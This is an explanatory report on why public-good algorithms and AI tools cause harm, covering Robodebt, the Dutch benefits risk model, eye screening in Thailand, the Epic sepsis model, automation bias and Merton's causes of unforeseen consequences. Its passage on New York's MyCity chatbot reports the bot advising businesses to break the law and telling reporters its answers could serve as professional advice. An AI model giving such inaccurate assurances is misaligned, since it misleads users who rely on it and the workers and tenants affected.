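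The government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for the inquiry. It pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a higher count of more than 500,000 victims. The inquiry also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

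The software did its arithmetic correctly, but the averaging rule and the way it was used were at fault. Tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging in individual cases, but the government kept the scheme going until November 2019. The Federal Court found it unlawful late that year.

Redress has taken much longer. In 2020 the government settled a class action worth A$1.2 billion, according to The New Daily (2023), and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. A court approved a further settlement in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that Robodebt has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people are due compensation. In September 2026 parliament passed a law to exempt the payments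 from tax and from the income tests for benefits.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch case, the tax office's benefits department used a risk model that learned from data. Between April 2013 and November 2019, the department used it to choose which applications for childcare and rent benefits staff should check by hand. The finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën) explained the model to parliament in its *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). About 583,000 households were receiving childcare benefit when the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the department.

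Staff trained the model on thousands of earlier applications that colleagues had judged correct or incorrect. Each month it gave every new or changed application a score from 0 to 1, using indicators such as income, family situation and the distance between home and nursery. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Staff checked as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for, without knowing the scores or why those applications had been selected.

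From 2014 to 2019, they checked about 79,000 people in this way. According to a second letter, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented in this group. One indicator raised the score of applicants without Dutch nationality. The data protection authority found this unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the finance minister. The department had removed the indicator by 2019, but the model also used the age of a person's citizen service number to estimate how long they had been in the country, which the ministry later linked to nationality too. The ministry attributes part of the overrepresentation to people on low incomes receiving the highest benefits, but says it cannot rule out bias.

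Officially, the model only picked applications for a check, as Amsterdam's later welfare model was meant to do, and staff made every decision. But the check itself did harm, because the department held back the first payment of a new benefit, sometimes for months, or any increase in an existing one. Families had to supply the evidence, and the department wrongly reduced their benefit if documents did not arrive or if it failed to record them properly.

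Strict law then made the damage worse. Until late 2019, staff could stop a family's childcare benefit and demand repayment because some information was missing or the parents had not paid a small part of their share of the fees. In *Speech Michiel van Nispen* (2024), Van Nispen quoted a mother whom the tax office had told to repay €125,000. He chaired the parliamentary inquiry, the parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening, whose report *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law") blamed all three branches of the state.

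Even a perfectly accurate model would not have prevented this, because it would still have found parents who had missed a small payment, and the department would still have demanded the whole benefit back. Many other victims were caught up in fraud investigations into whole childcare agencies. The department did pass risk scores to a team that helped to start such investigations, although the ministry told parliament otherwise in 2021. Under a more proportionate law, the same model would have caused fewer disasters but would still have discriminated, because foreigners would have faced more checks and delays.

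The strict law could also have distorted the model. If staff recorded an application as incorrect because a document was missing, the model would have learned to flag families who struggle with paperwork. The model was meant to spare families large repayments by catching mistakes early. The ministry says that the department evaluated how the model worked technically, how staff handled the cases and how much money it brought in, but gave too little thought to the model's purpose and overall results.

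In December 2020 the government promised €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and tens of thousands have applied. In April 2022 the ministry was still examining whether to compensate people solely because the model had selected them.

### What makes an error rate acceptable?

Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. In the invented state, the system flags about 25 lawful parcels for every illegal one. Acting on every flag does more good than harm only if a false alarm does less than one twenty-fifth as much harm as a correct flag does good. A second look at a sharper image takes a few minutes of staff time and could easily meet that test, but a fine that a farmer has to borrow money to pay would not. At a specificity of 99%, there are about 1.2 false flags for each correct one, so a false alarm can do up to about 80% as much harm as a correct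 flag does good. That error rate might justify responding to a flag with an unannounced inspection, but hardly with a prosecution.

Severity should be settled first, but how easily people can recover also matters. A government can refund a wrongly collected debt, but a family that has missed its rent in the meantime may already have lost its home. Missing a real case can also cause irreversible harm. An old forest takes generations to grow back, so it is reasonable to accept many false alarms about forest loss when each leads only to an inspection. Inspections and penalties therefore need different thresholds.

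The burden of proof determines what happens in cases that nobody can settle. Suppose the state fines all 20,600 flagged owners unless they prove that their land is lawful, and half of the lawful owners cannot find the papers. It will fine 800 offenders and 9,900 innocent people. Now suppose the state has to prove each offence first, and that it succeeds against 90% of the offenders and, by mistake, against 1% of the lawful owners. It will fine 720 offenders and 198 innocent people. With the same software, moving the burden of proof to the state spares 9,702 innocent owners and lets 80 more offenders go.

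Appeals can reduce the remaining harm if they are cheap, quick and open to people without a lawyer, and if no penalty applies until the appeal is over. But a successful appeal normally corrects only one case. After tribunals rejected Robodebt's method, the scheme continued because the government did not apply their reasoning to everyone else. Complaints can reveal a shared fault only if someone looks at them together. Even then, as in Kenya, people who benefit from an error will not report it.

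## Why do tools that passed their tests fail in use?

A deployer that knows a tool's sensitivity and specificity can estimate before launch how many of its flags will be wrong. But tests measure those figures under particular conditions, and the figures can change when the tool is used on blurred images, on different patients or in a new season. The tool may also change how the people who work with it behave.

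### Eye screening in Thai clinics

When Google Health tried out its diabetic retinopathy software in Thailand, the country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google's model could in principle return a result in under ten minutes, and it had been more than 90% accurate in the laboratory.

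For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched eye screenings and interviewed nurses over eight months at 11 clinics that used the system to assess eye scans. They found that the system needed better images than the clinics could reliably produce. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject poor ones. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

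At first, patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses sometimes believed that a rejected image showed a healthy eye, and they lost time retaking or editing it. The clinics also had to upload every image for processing, and several had slow internet. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic could screen only ten in the first two hours.

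A test that uses only clear images doesn't measure the effects of rejecting unclear ones. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, and the software cannot grade the images of one person in five. It grades 800 people, 80 of them sick, and at a sensitivity of 90% it finds 72. The clinic refers the other 200 people, 20 of them sick, for another examination. If half of those 20 go, the programme finds 10 more, for a total of 82. The clinic has also referred 180 healthy people because their images couldn't be graded, five times as many as the 36 the software would wrongly flag at a specificity of 95%.

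A realistic guess is that half of referred patients will attend their referral. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes a Rwandan trial in which 51.5% of patients attended when they heard the AI-supported result immediately, compared with 39.6% when they had to wait for a human grader.

Google's team fixed part of the problem without changing the model. As Beede explained in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), eye specialists began to review ungradable images alongside the patient's records, so that only patients who needed a referral had to travel.

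Two years later, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reported good clinical results from 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The software found 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, with a specificity of 95.4%. But the study left out patients whose eyes the staff could not photograph. A commentary, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022), noted that the connection and camera problems still had no validated solutions, and that patients with a positive result might not find a specialist to treat them.

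In 2025 Google and its partner Perceptra announced plans to screen about 1 million people in underserved Thai communities over ten years (The Nation Thailand, *Google, Perceptra offer AI-powered diabetic retinopathy screening*, 2025). Image quality and the supply of specialists will probably matter more to those patients than a small gain in the model's accuracy.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs and can kill within days. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want software that detects sepsis before staff do. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals adopted.

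*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%), and the model caught 843 of these cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), of which only 12% involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis it caught had not received antibiotics in time.

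In an outside test, the sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing would give 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in other outside tests of the same version.

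Part of the gap between Epic's own test results and the outside ones arose because Epic defined sepsis by billing codes and the outside researchers used clinical criteria. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of the cases it detected were ones doctors already suspected. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

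Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits in four American health systems. The new version performed better in all four, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set each one's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

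| Second version of the model | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision, per hospital visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case that begins within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

A threshold that suits one hospital can be badly wrong for another. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The last row is the equivalent of the rejected eye images. In the first hour, the model cannot give a reliable score without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria by then and had no count. At Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining cases would mean catching only about 42% of all cases, although nobody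 could have given the excluded patients much advance warning.

In August 2025, by Epic's own count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. The 2021 results are therefore still relevant to some users, even though the product has since been updated. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not study whether the alerts save lives.

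### Drift

A tool can also pass a good test in the right hospital and get worse later. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in how those inputs relate to outcomes, that can make its outputs less reliable. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* notes that the inputs in eye screening can change when a clinic adopts a new way of taking images, a camera's calibration shifts or different patients start to come. For this reason, Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* lists "launch means success" as a myth.

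The link between inputs and outcomes can change even if the inputs stay the same. A radio in a Kenyan home might have been a sign of moderate wealth in 2021, but it would be a poor guide to income once cheap phones replaced radios. A chatbot's correct answer about the minimum wage becomes wrong on the day the wage rises.

A tool can also cause drift by changing what people do. Suppose a sepsis alert leads a doctor to treat an infection so early that it never becomes sepsis. The records then show an alert without sepsis, which counts as a false positive even though the alert helped prevent it.

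Alerts can also make a model appear more accurate than it is. Under the criteria that Wong, Currey and colleagues used, a patient counts as having a suspected infection if staff order a laboratory culture and give antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for some other reason, the false alarm becomes a recorded case of sepsis. The researchers think this had little effect on their results, because the rate of sepsis did not change after the switch and the old version had already been producing alerts. But they say the problem has no standard solution. When a model's measured accuracy changes, a hospital therefore has to rule out chance and then find out whether the patients, the staff or the model changed.

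### Why a pilot can miss bias

A team deliberately changes a tool's setting when it takes the tool to new regions or languages. Howson warns that bias can grow as an application's user base becomes larger and more diverse.

Often the bias was there during the pilot, but too few people were affected for anyone to notice. In an invented example, a pilot screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease, and 5% of patients speak a minority language. The software finds 60% of sick people in this minority, compared with 90% of other sick people, perhaps because minority-language speakers misunderstand the nurse's instructions and move during the photograph. With only five sick people from the minority in the pilot, there is about a one-in-three chance that the software finds at least four of them, which would look normal. The overall sensitivity is 88.5%, which is too close to 90% to reveal the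 problem.

If the government then screens a million people, the minority will include 5,000 sick people. The software will miss 2,000 of them, instead of the 500 it would miss if it worked as well for them as for everyone else.

A larger pilot solves this problem only if it includes the people and conditions the tool will be used with. If farmers test a crop-disease app only in the dry season, the results can't show how well it works on wet-season leaves, however many photographs they take. The team has to test the tool in each new season, region or language before relying on it there, and report the results separately.

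A difference in accuracy between groups does not always mean that a model treats them unequally. Wong, Currey and colleagues checked the second version of Epic's sepsis model by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Its accuracy varied with how common sepsis was in each group, but they found no other major differences. In their data, accuracy depended more on the hospital.

### When staff trust a tool too much or too little

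Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A nurse may act on a wrong flag, or overlook a sick patient because the software didn't flag them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites two early experiments that fit this description. In one, doctors moved their eyes less during a bowel examination when software was also looking for growths. In the other, doctors were worse at finding breast cancer on scans when they expected help from software.

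Alert fatigue has the opposite effect. People who receive many false alarms begin to ignore all alerts, including the correct ones. About seven in eight alerts from the first Epic model were false, so a nurse who dismissed every one would usually have been right. If staff ignored half the alerts at random, the alerts would bring about a sixth of sepsis cases to their attention, instead of about a third.

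Hospitals can suppress repeated alerts about the same patient. Wong, Currey and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, which greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were false. They suggest that a nurse, or staff in a team meeting, sort the true alerts from the false ones, and the hospital must plan for the time this takes. Tracking how often staff override the tool's outputs can help a deployer see which habit is forming, since a rate near zero may mean that nobody is checking.

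### Does using AI make doctors worse without it?

Budzyń and colleagues investigated a slower effect, the loss of skill. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen raises the rate, by 8.1 percentage points according to a review of 20 randomised trials that the researchers cite.

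Four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021 as part of a trial, which switched it on or off depending on the date of the examination. The researchers could therefore compare examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, when the doctors were still getting used to the software. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

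| | Examinations | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and alarming symptoms. A trial that compared only the groups in the last two rows would show a gain of about three points with the software, but the doctors had found more adenomas before they had it. That fall, from 28.4% to 25.3%, could be due to chance.

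The researchers suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. Their study cannot prove this, because doctors were not randomly assigned to work with or without AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and the new patients may have been healthier, which would lower the detection rate. They were younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and the study adjusted for age only by dividing patients into those under 60 and those 60 or older. But more of them were men, which should have raised the detection rate.

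The researchers also had no record of how long each doctor spent looking, which would have helped distinguish haste from lost skill. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed almost the same at about 0.06 per examination. If the effect is real, a lapse in attention seems more likely than lost skill, because three months is a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill. A lapse in attention would also be easier to reverse. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that more studies are needed and that there is no established solution yet.

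A hospital can prepare for a software failure without waiting for those studies. It could schedule some examinations without AI and track their detection rate separately to learn how its doctors might cope.

### What human review can guarantee

Deployers often promise that a person will check the software's output. In the Thai eye study, retina specialists in the clinics' regions read every image as a safeguard, but they found only 84.8% of the sight-threatening cases, while the software found 91.4%. Specificity was almost the same for both. A panel of other specialists supplied the ground truth.

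The value of the check depends on what happens when the software and the specialists disagree. The table applies the study's figures to 1,000 hypothetical patients, 100 of whom have the disease, on the assumption that the software and the specialists make unrelated mistakes.

| Who decides on a referral | Sick people found | Healthy people referred |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 91 | 41 |
| Specialist alone | 85 | 41 |
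| Either one is enough | 99 | 80 |
| Both must agree | 78 | 2 |

If a specialist has to confirm each of the software's flags before a referral, the programme refers almost no healthy people but misses more sick people than the software would alone. If a flag from either the specialist or the software is enough, the programme finds almost everyone who is sick but needs far more appointments. Real results would be less extreme, since a blurred image is difficult for both. Automation bias would reduce the benefit further, because a reviewer who tends to agree with the software adds little.

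Human review can therefore guarantee that someone had the chance to stop a mistake and that someone is accountable for the decision, but not that the reviewer will notice the mistake. Reviewers who see only flagged cases will never find the ones the tool missed. They also cannot correct a badly chosen target, such as medical spending, by checking whether the software predicted it correctly.

Human review is more likely to be a useful check when reviewers have enough time, information the software lacks and the authority to overrule it. They can write down their own opinion before they see the software's, so that the software doesn't influence them. A deployer can slip cases with known answers into the reviewers' work and count how many of the software's mistakes they catch. If reviewers miss most of the mistakes, the deployer should not present human review as a safeguard.

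### New York's business chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners understand local rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was supposed to draw on more than 2,000 city web pages. No expert reviewed its answers before users saw them, so users had to check the answers themselves, even though they were asking because they did not know the rules.

In March 2024 The Markup and THE CITY, two news organisations, reported that the bot was advising businesses to break the law. It said employers could take a cut of workers' tips, shops could refuse cash and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. It also got the minimum wage wrong. The reporters did not measure how many owners followed the advice. The people with the most to lose were workers and tenants who might never have used the bot.

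A city spokesperson defended the chatbot, telling Engadget that it had given thousands of people timely and accurate answers (*NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information*, 2024). Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems but kept the bot online. The city put up a more prominent warning not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. When reporters asked the bot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024).

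The city later improved some answers and appeared to restrict the questions the bot would take. In March 2025 it widened the bot's scope from business to city services in general. Nine months later, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the bot was still in testing and its answers were still not consistently accurate.

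Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the city's chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and cited its cost of around half a million dollars as an example of waste. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city had taken it down by 4 February. A new city office meant to assess such tools and take complaints from the public was due by June 2026, but City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found no sign of it in July.

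### When the supplier changes the model

During the 2024 tests, a lawyer asked the MyCity bot whether tenants may withhold rent if their landlord fails to make repairs, and the answer was no. The Markup then asked it the same question twice, word for word, and both answers were very different from the one the lawyer got. The city may have been editing the bot. Language models also usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question.

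A change by the supplier could have the same effect. An organisation that builds a service on another company's language model typically sends each question to that company's computers. The supplier can replace the model, alter its filters or retire the version that the deployer tested. The service then changes without any decision by the deployer, whose test results describe a model no longer in use. Even a better model can cause problems, for example if it answers questions that the old one refused and the deployer never checked those answers.

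Prediction tools carry the same risk. In their 2021 study, Wong, Otles and colleagues treated a score of 6 or more on the first Epic model as an alert. On the second version, the four health systems needed thresholds between 14 and 37 to reach a sensitivity of 60%. A hospital that switched versions but kept its threshold at 6 would get many more alerts than it planned for.

Deployers can ask for a contract that keeps the version unchanged or requires notice of changes. They can also keep a list of typical questions with answers that a lawyer has checked, and use it to test the service on a schedule and after every known update. They should ask each question several times, because one correct answer may be luck. Someone has to revise the list when the law changes, or the test will pass outdated answers and fail correct ones.

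## Why do well-meaning organisations miss or ignore harm?

In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton published *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, a short paper on why people who act with a clear aim so often cause things they did not foresee. Merton was writing about social action in general, long before AI, and gave five causes:

1. Ignorance. People act before they know enough, often because finding out more would take time and effort that they need for other things.
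2. Error. They misjudge the situation, or assume that what worked before will work again.
3. Absorption in the immediate interest, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". They want the intended result so much that they do not consider other effects.
4. Basic values. They feel that their values require the action, so they do not ask what will follow from it. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic, in which hard work and thrift produced wealth that then undermined the self-denial behind it.
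5. Self-defeating prediction. A public forecast changes what people do, and so does not come true. Karl Marx's forecast that workers would sink into misery encouraged them to organise, which helped to prevent it.

Ignorance and error explain part of what went wrong in the earlier cases. Google's team did not know how well its eye-screening software would work in dim rooms and on slow internet until they watched nurses use it. Robodebt's averaging rule treated irregular pay as steady. Predictions can also defeat themselves, which matters mainly for measurement. For example, if a sepsis alert leads to early treatment that prevents sepsis, the alert is counted as a false alarm.

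These causes do not explain why organisations carry on after being told about a problem. Consultants warned Kenya's health authority before it launched its premium model, and tribunals repeatedly rejected Robodebt's method. Better information can correct ignorance and error, but an organisation absorbed in its immediate interest, or sure of its values, may not use the information it has. Merton also cautioned that people's intentions are hard to establish afterwards because they may rationalise them. It is therefore worth checking whether anyone foresaw a harm that an organisation calls unforeseen.

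### Money for the launch but not for the upkeep

Organisations that build AI for the public good often have an immediate interest in winning their next grant. *Funding AI for Good* (Lin, Kawakami and colleagues, 2025) analysed 19 calls for proposals and 16 grant announcements in which 23 funders described what they wanted to pay for. These 35 documents dated from 2017 to 2025 and covered about $410 million in funding. The study examined how each document described the problem, what results the funder expected, who could apply and what help the funder offered.

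Support lasted between three months and five years, with a median of 18 months. The documents generally made no provision for the period after launch. Google's AI Impact Challenge asked applicants how they would sustain their work after the grant, but did not make clear whether more money would be available. In a call for climate projects in Africa, Canada's International Development Research Centre and the Swedish aid agency Sida expected teams to find further funding themselves.

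The criteria for choosing projects also favoured what a team can show early. Google judged whether projects entered in its challenge could grow, and suggested measures such as speed, accuracy and cost. A team can report all of these on launch day, while harm may take months to appear and someone has to look for it. Some funders asked for more. The Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets, wanted applicants to ensure that local people would maintain and use the data, and the Wellcome Trust required applicants for a mental health prize to address bias and ethics.

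Calls for proposals are imperfect evidence of how funders behave, since a funder may renew a working system's grant without a public call. But researchers who build such systems also describe a shortage of money for upkeep. For *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed six experienced researchers and added their own experience, covering 19 projects in all. University careers depend on publishing papers, and one interviewee said that "maintenance is even harder, because you cannot get publications out of it". The students who built a system graduate, and the volunteers who learned to use it leave. One team gave wildlife organisations grants to hire people to deploy and maintain its system, but the organisations needed more support than students could provide.

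Early delays use up a project's limited time. Another interviewee spent a year persuading a partner to share data. On a grant of median length, that would leave six months to build, test and deploy the system, which is too short to see how it performs in every season.

Money is also tight. Majumdar and colleagues cite a McKinsey report in which 55% of such projects received less than $250,000. Suppose a team wants to know how many sick people its screening tool misses. Examining 500 patients whom the tool did not flag, at $50 each, would cost $25,000, at least a tenth of such a grant. The check would most likely produce a lower accuracy figure than the one in the team's grant application. A team with no wish to hide harm may still skip the check because nobody has asked for it.

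The same McKinsey report found that 72% of projects never got beyond research and development. Those systems cannot give a patient a wrong result, so the lack of upkeep is most dangerous in the minority that people come to rely on. If a clinic changes its camera two years after the grant has ended, the people who would have recognised the risk may all have moved on. This is an inference from the incentives, as Majumdar and colleagues asked why projects fail to reach users, not what happened to the users. They interviewed only six people, all researchers in the eastern United States, and nobody from a partner organisation.

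### When objections look like misunderstandings

Sometimes a team hears about a problem and misunderstands it. ergoCub, the robotics project in GPAI's 2023 mentoring round, was working on wearable devices to prevent injuries at work. These devices typically record how a person moves and lifts, and software estimates the strain on the body so an employer can redesign a task before it injures someone.

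According to GPAI's report on the round, workers feared for their privacy. The developers thought the workers had misread the project's intent, but the mentors considered the concerns legitimate. The team also had a funding deadline, which gave it a reason to prefer the quicker answer.

A record of every lift also shows who works slowly, who rests often and whose back is getting worse. An employer could use it to decide whom to dismiss, even if the developers meant well. A contract that kept individual records from managers might prevent this, as might a device that reported only the strain of each task and not who did it. A team that sees the fear as a misunderstanding rather than an objection will write a better leaflet instead of changing who can see the data.

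Carelessness probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since GPAI's summit that year listed the ergoCub team among its "Responsible AI change makers", as CEIMIA notes. Confidence in a purpose can make this mistake easier, because people who know they mean well may look for the fault in whoever objects. This is close to Merton's fourth cause, basic values.

Some objections do rest on misunderstandings. One researcher whom Majumdar and colleagues interviewed said that partners often worry about a different kind of AI from the one being offered. But the researcher also said that schools and local governments were wary because earlier work with universities had gone badly, sometimes because information had leaked. Explaining the technology better would help with the first worry but not the second.

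It can be hard to tell from a team's own account whether an objection to its work was sound or self-interested. One of the paper's authors presented a locust-forecasting model to a UN official, the organisation's leading locust expert, and the project ended soon afterwards. The paper attributes the official's scepticism to a wish to protect their turf and expertise. That may be true, but the paper does not give the official's side, and someone with that expertise could have had sound reasons to doubt a new model.

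In another project, a government minister welcomed AI for wildlife protection, but the rangers said they needed better shoes and guns, because the poachers were better armed. Explaining how AI works would not have answered their objection. A team can test an objection by asking whether it would still hold if everyone involved had the best intentions. The rangers' objection would still hold, and so would the workers' fear about ergoCub, because a future manager could misuse the records whatever the developers had intended.

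### Wildlife cameras and the women of Corbett

The workers feared that someone would take a tool built for one purpose and use it for another, which researchers call function creep. It has already happened with wildlife cameras in India.

Authorities at the Corbett Tiger Reserve in northern India monitor the forest with drones and camera traps, which photograph whatever passes. Trishant Simlai, a researcher at Cambridge, spent 14 months interviewing 270 people who live around the reserve, including many women. The women are allowed to collect firewood and grass in some areas at the edge of the forest, according to Mongabay's *Camera traps, drones meant for wildlife can spy on women* (2024). Many also spend long hours there to escape difficult homes, in a region where domestic violence and alcoholism are widespread.

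The University of Cambridge reports that Simlai found rangers deliberately flew drones over women to frighten them out of the forest, although the women had a legal right to collect there. In 2017 a camera trap photographed an autistic woman relieving herself. Local men working as temporary forest staff circulated the picture to humiliate her marginalised community, and people from her village set camera traps on fire, according to Down To Earth's *Wildlife camera traps monitoring local women, altering how they experience forest*. The Independent's *Wildlife camera traps used to spy on and harass women* reports that some men encouraged the surveillance to stop women "straying".

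The cameras can do harm even when nobody misuses them. Women sing while collecting firewood, which helps keep elephants and tigers away. Near a camera they sing and talk more quietly because they do not know who is watching or listening, and some go deeper into the forest to avoid being seen. Both habits make them more likely to surprise a dangerous animal. A tiger has since killed one of the women Simlai interviewed, although this does not establish that a camera contributed to her death.

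The two problems need different remedies. If staff had deleted every picture of a person immediately, nobody could have circulated the 2017 photograph. But a woman who comes across a camera cannot know what will happen to her picture, so she may still fall silent. In Mongabay's interview *Trishant Simlai on challenging the exploitative nature of conservation surveillance* (2025), Simlai said the forest has no signs telling people they are under surveillance, and called for clear guidelines. Signs would end the secrecy but could also make more women fall silent or stay away.

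None of this required AI. Many conservation projects use image-recognition software to sort camera-trap pictures. This software could reduce the harm or add to it, since a program that finds pictures of people so that staff can delete them can also be used to watch those people. *The Gendered Forest* (Simlai and colleagues, 2024) describes digital conservation technologies as "easily co-opted for purposes beyond conservation". The Dutch benefits department similarly passed scores meant for choosing routine checks to a team that helped to start fraud investigations.

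Long interviews can uncover this kind of harm, which a count of tigers or working cameras would miss. But they cannot show how often rangers flew drones at women, or how many women changed their habits. The university's account of the rangers' motives also includes no reply from the reserve. Jaime Paneque-Gálvez, a researcher at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, told Science Media Centre Spain that such technologies often have negative effects on indigenous and local communities in and around protected areas, which suggests Corbett is not unique.

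Simlai said that nobody could have realised how badly cameras meant for mammals would affect women's mental health. What Merton called ignorance may describe the first cameras, though asking the women who used the forest every day would have taken little effort. Ignorance is a poor explanation for anything that happened after 2017, because by then the photograph had gone viral and villagers had burned the equipment.

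### Is "good" too vague a goal?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in *"Good" Isn't Good Enough* (2019) that "good" is too vague a goal for technical work. Computer scientists who set out to do good tend to treat the meaning of "good" as obvious, although people disagree about it. They also tend to assume that improving the technology will improve society.

Abu-Elyounes and Gentelet, in *‘AI for Social Good,’ is everywhere, but who is it good for?*, found definitions of the term "often broad, aspirational, and hollow". They want teams to measure each system's effect on disadvantaged groups, because an average benefit can hide a loss for the people least able to complain.

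Recent research is often just as vague. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles, 2026) surveyed 112 papers on AI agents for social good, which are systems that pursue goals by, for example, planning, monitoring or allocating resources. Of these, 82 (73%) gave no geographical setting, and only 28 (25%) reported any real-world use, even a small test. Papers on health or the environment gave a setting 37% to 40% of the time, but papers on institutions and social policy did so only 13% of the time, even though laws and politics differ greatly between countries. The survey relied on titles and abstracts, so some papers may name a place in the full text.

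Vague goals make harm easier to miss because almost nothing counts as failing to meet them. For example, if a reserve's goal in flying a drone is to protect nature, a woman running away from the drone doesn't count as a failure. It would if the goal were to count tigers without disturbing people who have a right to be there.

But a precise aim can still be the wrong one, as it was for the American hospital software that ranked patients by future medical costs. A loosely worded aim can also help people who disagree about details start working together. Green's argument is most useful as a reason to write down, before the launch, who should benefit, who might lose and what result would make the team stop, so that rangers, patients or workers have something specific to dispute.

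### The cost of not using a tool

Critics of public-good AI also have to consider what happens without it. To check the eyes of everyone with diabetes in Jalisco once a year, each of the state's retina specialists would have to examine about 10,000 people, or 40 every working day, on top of treating patients. Without software or other help, many people would go unchecked, and some would lose vision that treatment could have saved. Those losses rarely lead to an inquiry, because no system caused them.

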